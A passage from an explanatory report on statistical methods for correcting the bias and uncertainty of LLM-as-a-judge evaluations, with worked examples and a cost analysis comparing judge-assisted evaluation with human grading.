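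| Rogan–Gladen | (0.25 × 0.21 / 100 + 0.25 × 0.09 / 100) / 0.36 = 0.00208 | ±8.9 points |
| Plain PPI | (0.20 − 0.10²) / 200 = 0.00095 | ±6.0 points |
| Tuned PPI | 0.00125 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.00078 | ±5.5 points |

In the Rogan–Gladen row, 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3) is the uncertainty in the specificity, and 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) is the uncertainty in the sensitivity. Each is multiplied by 0.25, the square of the share of outputs it applies to, and their sum is divided by J². For plain PPI, 0.20 is the share of outputs on which the judge and the specialist disagree, and 0.10 is the judge's bias. For tuned PPI, 0.375 is the squared correlation between the judge's and the specialist's grades, J² × t(1 − t) / (p(1 − p)).

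All three corrections remove the ten-point bias, but Rogan–Gladen gives a less certain estimate than averaging the 200 labels without the judge. Lee and colleagues also adjust their interval for small samples, mainly by adding one success and one failure to each error-rate estimate. In this example, the adjustment widens the margin to 9.1 points.

The company has only 100 calibration labels. Its corrected score of 80% has a margin of about 10.5 points with Rogan–Gladen and 6.3 with tuned PPI. Averaging the 100 labels without the judge gives a margin of 7.8 points, so the judge helps only with tuned PPI. Even that margin is wider than the 5.5 points the company would have had if the specialist had spent all 20 hours grading.

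### Do the corrected intervals contain the truth?

Lee and colleagues simulated the example judge at 21 true pass rates between 0 and 100%. They ran 10,000 simulations at each rate, each with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 calibration labels. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where the bias was small. The corrected intervals contained it close to the intended 95% of the time at every pass rate.

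In a simulation, the judge's errors are guaranteed to follow the statistical model. Lee and colleagues tested the correction on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. They estimated how often each of six models beat its opponents, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and people's votes as the truth. In each of 100 trials, they used a random 10% of the votes for calibration. The raw win rates were noticeably biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials.

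They were also 18 to 27 points wide, so although a team could trust them, it couldn't use them to distinguish models of similar quality.

### Splitting the labels between good and bad outputs

A team that uses Rogan–Gladen doesn't have to keep good and bad outputs in their natural proportions. It needs a representative set of good outputs to estimate sensitivity and a representative set of bad ones to estimate specificity. Lee and colleagues show that, for an accurate judge, the interval is shortest when

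number of bad outputs ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q0) / (1 − q1)) × number of good outputs.

The first factor increases the number of labels for the more common kind, because errors on that kind affect the score more. The second increases the number for the kind the judge gets wrong more often. To estimate the error rates, the team first labels a small pilot set, for instance ten of each kind.

In the worked example, the ratio is 0.667 × √3 = 1.15, or 107 bad outputs and 93 good ones. This narrows the margin only from 8.9 points to 8.8. The rule matters more when most outputs are good. If the true pass rate were 90%, the rule would give about 50 bad outputs and 150 good ones, and the margin would be 7.5 points instead of 8.9 with an even split. The rule also gave shorter intervals than an even split in simulations by Lee and colleagues.

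In that case, however, a plain random sample would do just as well. It would contain about 20 bad outputs and 180 good ones and give a margin of 7.4 points. The specialist also can't tell which outputs are bad before grading them, so at a pass rate of 90% they would have to grade about 500 to find 50 bad ones. The rule is most useful when a team already has graded outputs to run a new judge on. The company's calibration labels are already a random sample, so it can use PPI.

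### When the labelled sample has a different pass rate

Human labels are expensive, so teams are tempted to reuse old ones. Suppose the specialist labelled 200 outputs last month, when 75% were good, but the assistant has got worse and now only 50% are good. The example judge passes 60% of the current outputs.

Last month the judge also passed 75%, so its average error was zero. Plain PPI therefore makes no correction this month and reports 60%, which is ten points too high. Tuned PPI, which gives last month's data a weight of 0.6, is further off, at 0.75 + 0.6 × (0.60 − 0.75) = 66%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct rate, 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%.

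PPI goes wrong when the mix of good and bad outputs changes, because it reuses the judge's average error, which depends on the share of outputs that are good. Rogan–Gladen instead reuses the judge's separate error rates on good and bad outputs, which can stay the same when the mix changes. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that held the true pass rate at 50% and varied the rate in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased.

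*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that PPI with old labels stays unbiased after the change only if its weight is 1/J, which turns it into Rogan–Gladen. Here the weight is 1.67, so the estimate is 0.75 + 1.67 × (0.60 − 0.75) = 50%. At that weight, PPI is as unstable as Rogan–Gladen when J is small.

The Rogan–Gladen correction still assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, which may be false for a new model. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) reports that in a partly simulated benchmark of four AI agents, reusing one set of error rates left a corrected score off by as much as 24.5 points.

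### Which correction is more precise

Lee and colleagues prefer their estimator because it tolerates a change in pass rate, though they accept that it can be less precise than the alternatives. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues assume that the labels are a random sample of the outputs under evaluation and recommend the opposite. They prove that, with large samples, plain PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. For pass/fail grades, tuned PPI has the lowest variance that any well-behaved method can reach without further assumptions.

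In their simulations, tuned PPI's intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI's. When the judge was right only 60% of the time on both good and bad outputs, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as tuned PPI's. They also estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 41 to 49 human labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI, 35 to 44 with plain PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, whose widest interval covered almost the whole range from 0% to 100%.

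These results don't contradict those of Lee and colleagues, because the two sets of results concern different questions. Tuned PPI is the better choice when there are fresh human labels for a random sample of outputs from the model under evaluation. If the labels are old and come from outputs with a different pass rate, its estimate is precise but wrong.

But the judges in the Arena test were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and tuned PPI seems to have gained nothing over the labels alone. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 labels alone give a 90% interval of about 24 to 26 points. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the claim in *PPI++* that its estimator is "never worse than classical inference" holds only when the number of labels is large. The team has to estimate the weight λ from the same few labels, and errors in the weight add to the variance. For normally distributed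 scores, tuned PPI with n labels improves on the labels alone only if the correlation between judge and human exceeds 1/√(n − 2). With 200 labels the threshold is 0.07, far below the 0.61 of the judge in the worked example. With 49 labels it is 0.15, which is about the correlation of the weakest judges in the Arena test.

Mani and colleagues also found that using the same labels to set the weight and compute the estimate tends to make the intervals too narrow. The standard remedy is cross-fitting, which splits the labels into two halves, applies the weight from each half to the other, and averages the results. Cross-fitting requires a somewhat stronger judge, with a correlation above 0.10 for 200 labels.

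*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (October 2026), an audit of LLM judges that rate AI on occupational tasks, found no gain from adding judge scores to human labels. The tuned intervals were 1% to 10% wider than those from human labels alone, and the judges predicted the human ratings no better than a simple model based only on which words a response contained. The audit also shows that a correction applies only to the number it was designed for. Shifting the judge's scores so that their average matched the human average almost eliminated the error in the mean rating, but the share of responses that scored 7 or higher was still wrong by a median of 11 points. A team that reports a pass rate should therefore correct that rate directly instead of correcting the average score.

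Fiedler compared the methods on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge and separate calibration labels for each model, Rogan–Gladen gave an interval of −64 to +53 points for this difference. Tuned PPI gave a much narrower interval, +6 to +24, which has the right sign but just misses the true value. Three of the four tuned PPI intervals for biology missed it in the same direction. Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, so its scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When J is this low, Fiedler advises treating every estimate with caution rather than looking for a better formula.

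The first half of premise 4 is therefore mostly right. A team can remove a judge's bias from the average score if it labels a fresh random sample from each model and the judge is reasonably good. The lay summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes PPI-style calibration as "often, though not always" more reliable. For its monthly score, the company should use tuned PPI with cross-fitting and publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity next to the result. Rogan–Gladen is better as a stopgap for months when the specialist has no time to label, provided nothing suggests the judge's error rates have changed. None of these methods corrects individual grades, so the company still wouldn't know which passing answers are bad.

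### Using limits on the judge's error rates

Sometimes a team doesn't know a judge's error rates but is confident that they don't exceed some limit. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) work out what the team can learn from the judge's scores in that case.

Suppose the example judge passes 60% of outputs, and the team knows only that its sensitivity is at least 0.9 and its specificity at least 0.7. The outputs it passes must include at least 90% of the good ones, so at most 0.60 / 0.9 = 67% of all outputs are good. The outputs it fails must include at least 70% of the bad ones, so at most 0.40 / 0.7 = 57% of all outputs are bad and at least 43% are good. The true pass rate is therefore between 43% and 67%, and having the judge grade more outputs can't narrow that range.

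Without limits on the judge's error rates, its scores are consistent with any true pass rate from 0 to 100%. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that this holds even if the team asks the judge repeatedly or adds other judges, because they might all share the same errors. Assuming that a judge passes good outputs at least as often as bad ones isn't enough, since a judge that passes both equally often also fits that assumption. The limits have to come from outside, normally from human labels. This approach doesn't overstate what a team knows, but the team still needs an expert.

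Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, combine human labels with limits on the judge's error rates. Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the pass rate, sensitivity and specificity that best fit all the human and judge grades. With large samples, it is as precise as tuned PPI. Their constrained version only considers error rates within certain ranges, which stops a few unrepresentative labels from pushing the estimate towards implausible error rates.

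The method uses the same human labels to set a range for each error rate, taking the middle 75% of the values that are plausible given the labels. In the worked example, sensitivity would range from roughly 0.86 to 0.93 and specificity from roughly 0.64 to 0.75. The ranges are wider when there are fewer labels.

The constrained method had up to about 9% lower mean squared error than tuned PPI and similar methods on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers. A 9% reduction is about what 10% more labels would give. A second version groups the outputs by how confident the judge is and fits each group separately. Its error on unsafe answers was more than 30% lower than the strongest alternative's when labels were scarce. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from accounting for the judge being more reliable on some outputs than on others.

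This method introduces some bias. Suppose a team fixed the example judge's specificity at 0.75 when it was really 0.70. Even with unlimited judged outputs, the estimate would be (0.60 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.65 = 54% instead of the correct 50%. Ranges are safer than fixed values, but Shen and colleagues point out that their theory covers only fixed values and doesn't account for using the same labels twice. They found gains in their tests, but a team that needs a defensible interval would be safer with tuned PPI.

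### Correcting head-to-head comparisons

Many evaluations ask which of two outputs is better, and a judge may then favour whichever answer it sees first. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, correct for this and for the judges' disagreements with people in a single model. They give each item in the comparison a quality score and each judge a number b for its preference for the first position. The log-odds that the judge prefers item i to item j are then

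The formula adds b to (score of i − score of j) if i comes first and subtracts b if i comes second.

A judge with b = 0.5 would choose the first of two equally good answers 62% of the time. If the team shows the judge some pairs in both orders, it can separate b from the quality scores.

DIAL next finds the ranking the judges share and the main ways they differ. It then uses a small number of human comparisons to work out which combination of these best matches people's preferences. With 20 models, human comparisons alone have to determine 19 separate differences in quality. If people broadly share the judges' common ranking, the human comparisons only have to determine one number, the overall size of the gaps. The expected error from limited human data is then about 19 times smaller.

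If people value something that none of the judges respond to, this shortcut introduces an error that more human comparisons can't remove. DIAL therefore includes a weight that moves the estimate towards the human comparisons alone. It chooses the weight by leaving out one human comparison at a time and checking how well the rest predict it. Cai and colleagues tested the method with 21 judges and more than 410,000 judgments on three sets of human preferences. It produced rankings close to people's from few human comparisons, including cases where those comparisons alone were too sparse to give a stable ranking.

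## How many human labels a judge can save

Even with tuned PPI, adding the judge to the company's 100 calibration labels reduces the margin of error only from 7.8 points to 6.3. The gain would have to be much larger for Premise 4, that few labels are enough, to be true.

### The sample efficiency factor

The variance of an average halves when the number of labels doubles, so a team can express any gain in precision as extra labels. The sample efficiency factor does this:

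factor = variance of direct grading / variance of the judge-assisted estimate,

where both use the same number of human labels. A factor of 1.5 means that 100 labels and a judge are as precise as 150 labels without one.

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass/fail grades, a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the judge's grades and the expert's on the model being evaluated.

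| Correlation r | r² | Largest possible factor | Labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.96 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.26 | 190 |

The share of labels saved is r², so a judge saves a large share only if its scores correlate very strongly with the expert's. The company's judge has a correlation of 0.60, so its 100 calibration labels are equivalent to 156 labels without a judge. That is fewer than the 200 answers the specialist could have graded in the same 20 hours.

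Having the judge grade more outputs barely helps, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of human labels. If the company's judge graded a million answers instead of 10,000, the factor would rise from 1.55 to 1.56.

A cleverer formula wouldn't help either, because tuned PPI already has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator when the human labels are a random sample and the method uses only the outputs' grades. Dorner and colleagues prove this with the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators.

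The agreement rate is a poor guide to the factor. The judge described earlier that passes a random 95% of answers has high agreement and no bias. But its correlation with the expert is zero, so its factor is 1 and it saves no human labels.

Sensitivity and specificity are more useful. For any judge that does at least as well as chance, r² lies between 4t(1 − t)J² and J, where t is the share of good outputs and J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For the company's judge, r² is between 0.19 and 0.55, so the factor is between 1.24 and 2.22. In tests by Dorner and colleagues, the actual factors were usually much nearer the lower limit.

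### The factor-two limit

The main theorem in the paper, which Dorner and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, is about judges that are no better than the model they grade. If the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score, then r² is at most one half and the factor is at most two. The team still needs at least half the human labels, however many outputs the judge grades.

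The condition is easiest to understand for yes/no questions, where the judge marks an answer correct if it matches its own. In that case, the agreement rate is the judge's accuracy on the questions, and the true score is the model's accuracy. For other tasks, the comparison makes sense only if judging an output is about as hard as producing it. The theorem also assumes pass/fail grades and a random sample of human labels.

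The one half comes from comparing the judge's agreement rate with the model's score. The judge agrees with the expert when it passes a good output or fails a bad one. The model's score is the share of outputs that are good, whether the judge passes or fails them. Good outputs that the judge passes count toward both figures, so if agreement is no higher than the score, the judge must fail at least as many good outputs as bad ones. At least half its fail verdicts are therefore wrong.

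For pass/fail grades, r² is the product of two differences:

r² = (share good among passes − share good among fails) × (pass rate of good outputs − pass rate of bad outputs).

For a judge that does better than chance, both differences are between 0 and 1. At least half of the failed outputs are good, so the first difference can't exceed one half, and neither can the product.

A judge can get close to a factor of two only in unusual conditions. For example, the factor is 1.98 if 99% of a model's outputs are good and the judge catches every bad one while wrongly failing an equal number of good ones. Most judges covered by the theorem do much worse. In the earlier yes/no example, an 80%-accurate judge grades a 90%-accurate model that is right whenever the judge is. The factor is about 1.01, so 100 human labels combined with the judge are about as useful as 101 labels alone. Dorner and colleagues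 prove that the factor cannot exceed 1.125 when the model is strictly better than the judge in this way.

The theorem doesn't cover the company's judge, because its 88% agreement rate is higher than the assistant's 80% score. A factor above two is therefore possible, but it would require a high correlation, and this judge's factor is only 1.56. The gain would shrink if the assistant improved. If 95% of the assistant's answers were good and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, agreement would be 93%, the theorem would apply, and the factor would be 1.25.

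Dorner and colleagues also give a more general limit. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the model it grades, with ε no greater than one, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. To save 90% of its labels, a team would therefore need a judge that makes at most a fifth as many errors as the model.

The experiments used models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, a judge's answers again replaced the answer key. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 judged six models, and majority votes of experts supplied the reference labels. The largest possible factor stayed below two, often far below, except when the best models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, on MMLU. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

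The results for particular models are out of date, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades. Better judges don't loosen the limit if the graded models improve just as fast.

One variation that did help was having Llama 3.1 405B give the probability that an answer was right, instead of a yes or no. This raised the factor for every model it judged. The factor slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, and stayed below two for models as capable as the judge or more so. Asking a judge for a probability takes almost no extra effort, so it is worth trying.

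Earlier attempts to save labels fit the same pattern. Dorner and colleagues report that a 2018 study of older automatic metrics found a gain of only about 10%. In later work with PPI, the gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

### When a corrected judge does worse than direct grading

A team with a fixed number of labels could ignore the judge and simply average them. Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction would do better than that. With many randomly chosen labels and unlimited judged outputs, it has the lower variance when

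t(1 − t) ≥ [t × q1(1 − q1) + (1 − t) × q0(1 − q0)] / J²,

where q1 is the judge's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The left side is the variance that each label contributes under direct grading, and the right side is the same for the corrected judge.

If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.854 for the correction to break even. At that threshold, it breaks even only when exactly half the outputs are good. As the judge improves, the correction at least breaks even over a wider range of proportions of good outputs.

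| Sensitivity and specificity | True pass rates at which the corrected judge wins |
|---|---|
| 0.854 | 50% only (a tie) |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |

This condition simplifies to r² ≥ 1/2, which is the factor-two limit in another form. The Rogan–Gladen factor is r² / (1 − r²), one less than the factor for tuned PPI. For the company's judge it is 0.56, so the correction makes the company's 100 labels worth only 56. Whenever a judge meets the condition of the theorem by Dorner and colleagues, Rogan–Gladen can at best tie with direct grading.

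Rogan–Gladen can do worse than direct grading because it doesn't use the share of labelled outputs that are good, which is all that direct grading uses. Tuned PPI can give a useless judge a weight of zero, which leaves just that share as the estimate. In theory, it can't do worse than direct grading, except through error in estimating the weight from few labels.

Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B, an early open model, and other models. None met the condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, which also compares answers. Lee and colleagues explain that a judge can have higher sensitivity and specificity on an easier task.

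The Arena result may understate how many labels a judge can save for a company with careful experts. Arena votes reflect the tastes of individual visitors, which even an excellent judge can't fully predict, and this lowers the measured correlation.

### Sampling by judge score

The judge can also help choose which outputs the specialist labels. In stratified sampling, the team sorts the outputs into groups by the judge's score, and the specialist labels a random sample from each group, in proportion to its size. The estimate is the average of the groups' mean human grades, weighted by each group's share of all outputs. The judge's scores don't enter this calculation, so they can't bias the estimate.

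The company's judge gives only two scores, pass and fail. The specialist would label 84 answers that passed and 16 that failed. If 76 of the 84 and 4 of the 16 are good, the estimate is

0.84 × (76 / 84) + 0.16 × (4 / 16) = 80%.

Stratified sampling has a margin of 6.3 points, the same as tuned PPI. A random sample might contain too many passes by chance. Stratified sampling prevents this, while tuned PPI corrects for it afterwards. Stratifying also avoids having to estimate a weight from a small number of labels. If the specialist hasn't started labelling, stratified sampling is simpler than tuned PPI with cross-fitting and should be about as precise.

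Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much each step contributes. They took four collections of outputs that people had already labelled in full, hid the labels, and revealed only those that a method selected. Three collections contained human preferences between pairs of answers. The fourth, AttributedQA, contained 1,000 answers from each of 19 systems, with human verdicts on whether the cited evidence supported the answer. In the main tests, each method could use labels for a quarter of the outputs.

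Sorting the outputs into ten score groups captured most of the benefit. On the preference data, the mean squared error was 1.07 to 1.62 times as large without score groups. For a large set of outputs, using the groups is therefore like having 7% to 62% more labels. On AttributedQA, the error without score groups was more than twice as large for many systems and nearly three times as large for one. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the judge's scores at random, so it came from the information in the scores.

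Adding a linear correction to sampling by score group reduced the remaining error by only 1.0% to 5.3%, even with the best possible weights, which a real team couldn't know. With weights estimated from the available labels, the correction made the preference results very slightly worse. Without score groups, correction alone reduced the error by about as much as the groups did. Sampling by score group and correction use the same information, so a team gains little from using both.

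Liu and colleagues suggest starting with five to ten score groups and using fewer when labels are scarce. One of their datasets had four task categories, so ten score groups per category made 40 groups. With 100 labels, 30 of the 40 groups received only two labels each, and using five score groups per category gave a lower error than using ten.

### Giving difficult outputs more labels

As described in the first section, Kim proposes having people grade more of the outputs for which the judge predicts human ratings poorly. Kim also uses the variance of the resulting estimate to calculate how many human and LLM ratings a study needs for a chosen statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size.

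Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 83% at the usual 5% significance level. With direct grading, it would need about 2,600 labels for each version of the assistant. With its judge and tuned PPI, it would still need about 1,700, even if the judge had graded far more outputs than that. With 100 labels per version, the company could reliably detect only a change of roughly 13 points.

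Using more of the labels on outputs where the judge is less reliable would barely change these numbers. For the company's judge, the best split of 100 labels is 78 on outputs the judge passed and 22 on outputs it failed, instead of 84 and 16. This split reduces the variance by about 2.5%.

It is hard to know in advance where the judge is unreliable. Liu and colleagues tried using the judge's own confidence to decide how many human labels to collect in each group of answers. Compared with proportional sampling, this lowered the error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but the change in error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. For one system, the judge was almost certain that the answers in the highest-scoring group were supported, while people agreed for only 77% of them. The judge was overconfident about this group, yet the method cut its human labels from 25 to five.

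An adaptive scheme instead has people label a pilot sample and uses the results to allocate the remaining labels. The first version Liu and colleagues tried had a higher error than allocation by the judge's confidence on all 19 systems, when both methods averaged all the labels in each group. Averaging the two allocations beat using the judge's confidence alone on 17 of the 19 systems. On the preference data, though, the averaged allocation won in only one of eight tests.

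Adaptive schemes can also make the results look more certain than they are. The usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time with the mixed allocation, and only 75% to 91% of the time with the purely pilot-based one. One cause is bias, which arises because the pilot results influence how many more labels a group gets, and therefore how much the pilot labels count in that group's average. The other is that a group with only a few labels often looks less variable than it is. Even when Liu and colleagues combined the labels in a way that avoided the bias, the median estimated variance was only 55% to 75% of the true variance.

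More elaborate methods choose individual outputs to label. One, RobustASI, beat a version of itself that sampled uniformly for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat simple proportional sampling by score group for only four. It also exceeded its label budget in about 48% of runs.

A lower average error doesn't guarantee better decisions, either. Allocating labels by the judge's confidence made most of the 19 scores more accurate, but it raised the chance of picking the wrong system as the best from 0.9% to 2.8%. A company choosing between assistants cares more about picking the best one than about the precision of each score. Proportional sampling therefore seems the best default unless a team has old labels to test a more complicated method on.

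### Combining several judges

A team may have access to several judges at different prices. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces MultiPPI, a method for dividing a budget among them. It uses a set of fully labelled outputs to estimate how the human and judge grades vary together. It then calculates how many further outputs each judge, or combination of judges, should grade and how much weight each should get.

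The researchers tested MultiPPI in three settings with 250 reference labels. In one, they estimated how often people preferred Claude 2.1 to GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. MultiPPI had a lower error at every budget than direct grading, PPI with either judge, or PPI with both judges grading everything. It relied mainly on Flash with a small budget and used both judges with a larger one. Using Pro alone was never worthwhile because its grades correlated with the human votes no better than Flash's.

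In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked mathematical solutions after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning. Longer reasoning made the judge more accurate but didn't remove its systematic bias, so a team would still need labels to correct it. The remaining test, on facts in biographies, used majority votes from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of human labels, so its results are weaker evidence about whether a judge saves experts' time.

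MultiPPI mainly makes better use of the money spent on judges. How many human labels it saves still depends on how closely the best weighted combination of judges tracks the expert. A second judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

### Ways round the limit

For a typical evaluation, a judge might save between a quarter and a half of the labels. Dorner and colleagues identify three situations in which a judge could save more than half.

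Some outputs are easier to check than to produce. AttributedQA probably belongs here, since checking whether a passage supports an answer is easier than finding both the answer and the passage. Liu and colleagues found gains above two on it, and GPT-4.1-mini's result on AlpacaEval also implies a factor of at least two. But a task that seems easier to check may still be hard for the judge. Checking a proof is often easier than finding one, yet GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates on the university-level proofs in QEDBench imply a factor of only about 1.5. The factor was low because the judge passed too many flawed proofs. The theorem doesn't explain it, since the judge's 82% agreement rate was well above the 68% of proofs that experts passed.

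A strong judge can also grade a much weaker model. This worked for Llama 2 7B on MMLU, but the gap had to be large. When GPT-4 gave pass/fail grades to Llama 3 70B, the factor stayed below two. This exception probably matters more to companies, which often use cheaper models in their products, than to laboratories testing their newest models, though it helps less as the product gets better.

The remaining option is to train a judge for the task. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) leaves the judge's weights unchanged and trains a small correction to the numbers the judge computes partway through reading an output. The training data are individual human ratings, including cases where people disagree. On two datasets, with human labels for 10% of the outputs under evaluation, the trained judge raised the effective sample size by 38–39% over human labels alone. The untrained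 judge gave little gain or made the estimate worse.

That improvement is worthwhile, but the factor is still only about 1.4, and it excludes the human ratings used for training. The main judge was also a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so a stronger one might do better. Lyu and colleagues found that the correction transferred poorly between tasks and that its advantages were mixed when training data were scarce, so it probably wouldn't suit the company, which has only 50 tuning labels.

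## What each approach costs and when the switch pays

The company needs about 36% fewer labels for the same precision when it uses its judge. The other part of premise 4, that this lowers the total cost, depends on how much the company spends to build the judge and keep checking it.

### The two bills

Direct grading costs

N × h,

where N is the number of outputs people grade and h is the price of one human grade. A judge costs

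B + m × k × h + N × a,

where B is the cost of building it, m is the number of labels in each check, k is the number of checks and a is the price of one machine grade. The two bills are equal when

N = (B + m × k × h) / (h − a).

RAND's study gives realistic values for two of these prices. Dev and colleagues paid nonexperts $60 an hour, so grading 47 essays cost $300, or a little over $6 each. GPT-4.1 graded the same number for $0.19, or 0.4 cents each. If the company's specialist also costs $60 an hour and grades ten answers an hour, and its LLM judge costs the same per answer as GPT-4.1 did, then h is $6 and a is $0.004.

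The specialist spends ten hours on the rubric, the judge's mistakes and the tuning labels, which costs $600. Suppose an engineer also spends 40 hours at $100 an hour collecting outputs, writing the code that runs the judge and testing prompts. Building the judge then costs $4,600. One check uses the 100 calibration labels and costs another $600. The break-even point is

(4,600 + 600) / (6 − 0.004) ≈ 867 outputs.

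The specialist's 20 hours account for 200 of those outputs, since the specialist could have graded that many in the same time. The engineer's pay would have bought the other 667 grades. A more expensive specialist lowers the break-even point, because the engineer's pay would buy fewer grades. At $500 an hour, the top rate for an oncologist in *Metric Match*, the break-even point falls to about 280. It can't fall below 200 unless the judge takes less of the specialist's time.

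Falling model prices reduce only the term *a*. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year for two mathematics tests. But even if machine grading were free, the company's break-even point would fall by less than one output, because nearly all the judge's cost is people's time. Model prices matter more when each grade requires reading a long document, or when a team grades millions of outputs.

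### A one-off study and a weekly test

A regression test reruns a fixed set of questions after each update to see whether anything has got worse. Suppose the company runs a 500-question test every week for a year. The table compares that year of testing with a one-off study of 10,000 answers.

| | One-off study | Weekly test, weekly checks | Weekly test, monthly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 26,000 | 26,000 |
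| People grade everything | $60,000 | $156,000 | $156,000 |
| Building the judge | $4,600 | $4,600 | $4,600 |
| Checks, 100 labels each | $600 | $31,200 | $7,200 |
| Machine grades | $40 | $104 | $104 |
| Judge, total | $5,240 | $35,904 | $11,904 |
| Break-even point | 867 outputs | 115 a week | 38 a week |

With weekly checks, labels make up 87% of the cost of using the judge. Running the test for more years would spread the building cost further, but the break-even point would never fall below 100 outputs a week, because the specialist already labels that many for the checks. Monthly checks cut the total cost by two thirds. They are safe only if the judge's error rates hold steady for a month, and the company should also recheck after any change to the rubric, the judge's model or the assistant. A company that makes such changes every few days might end up paying for weekly checks even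 if it planned monthly ones.

### What the company wants to know

The table often overstates the judge's advantage, because a company that only wants an average score wouldn't pay people to grade everything. Having people grade a random sample of 200 answers costs $1,200 and gives a margin of 5.5 points. With the judge and tuned PPI, about 128 human labels give the same margin. That saves $432 per evaluation, or $392 after paying for 10,000 machine grades. The savings cover the $4,600 cost of building the judge in the twelfth evaluation, after about three months of weekly evaluations or a year of monthly ones. Four hours of engineering per evaluation would cancel the savings.

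For a one-off average, the judge is worth using only if direct grading would take more than about 2,100 labels, which is enough for a margin of error of 1.7 points. Few teams need that much precision, so most should have people grade a sample.

Comparing close systems takes far more labels. With direct grading, reliably detecting the three-point improvement in the previous section's example takes about 2,600 labels per version and costs $31,200 in total. With the judge, it takes about 1,700 labels per version and costs about $25,300, including the building cost and 40,000 machine grades per version. The judge therefore pays for itself on the first comparison, though the specialist would still spend 340 hours labelling.

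Comparing the judge's raw scores without labels gives a reasonable early warning, but the company shouldn't choose between versions based on a small difference in those scores. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both versions, a true rise from 80% to 83% moves its score from 84% to about 85.7%. With 10,000 answers per version, the company would detect that rise about nine times in ten, and the machine grades would cost $80. But the judge's score would rise almost as much if the assistant hadn't improved and the judge's specificity had slipped from 60% to 52%. With 100 calibration labels, the company can estimate specificity only to within about 21 points, so it couldn't rule this out.

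Sometimes the company needs a verdict on every output, for instance to withdraw bad answers before customers see them. Grading only a sample can't provide this. The judge's advantage is largest here, because it costs $5,240, while having the specialist grade everything costs $60,000 and takes 1,000 hours. But at the judge's measured error rates, about 800 of the 8,400 answers it passes are bad, and about 400 of the 1,600 it fails are good. The specialist could reread all the failed answers for another $9,600 and recover the 400 good ones. That would still be much cheaper than grading everything, but the 800 bad answers would reach customers. PPI can't correct these individual verdicts, because it corrects only the average.

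So the part of premise 4 about cost holds when a team needs a verdict on each of many outputs, or repeats an evaluation often enough to recover the cost of building the judge. It usually doesn't hold when the team needs only a single average.

### What RAND's saving leaves out

Dev and colleagues published the clearest cost comparison so far. Their best judge was faster than the nonexperts, grading the 47 essays in 10 seconds and the 48 biology answers in 16 seconds. Even at a crowd-work rate of about $16 an hour, people would have cost roughly 400 times as much as the judge.

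The judge was also at least as accurate as the nonexperts. Its grades were closer to the experts' on average, by 3% of the grading scale on the essays and 1.5% on the biology answers, though the biology difference could easily be chance. Only three nonexperts graded each set, so this is weak evidence about nonexperts in general.

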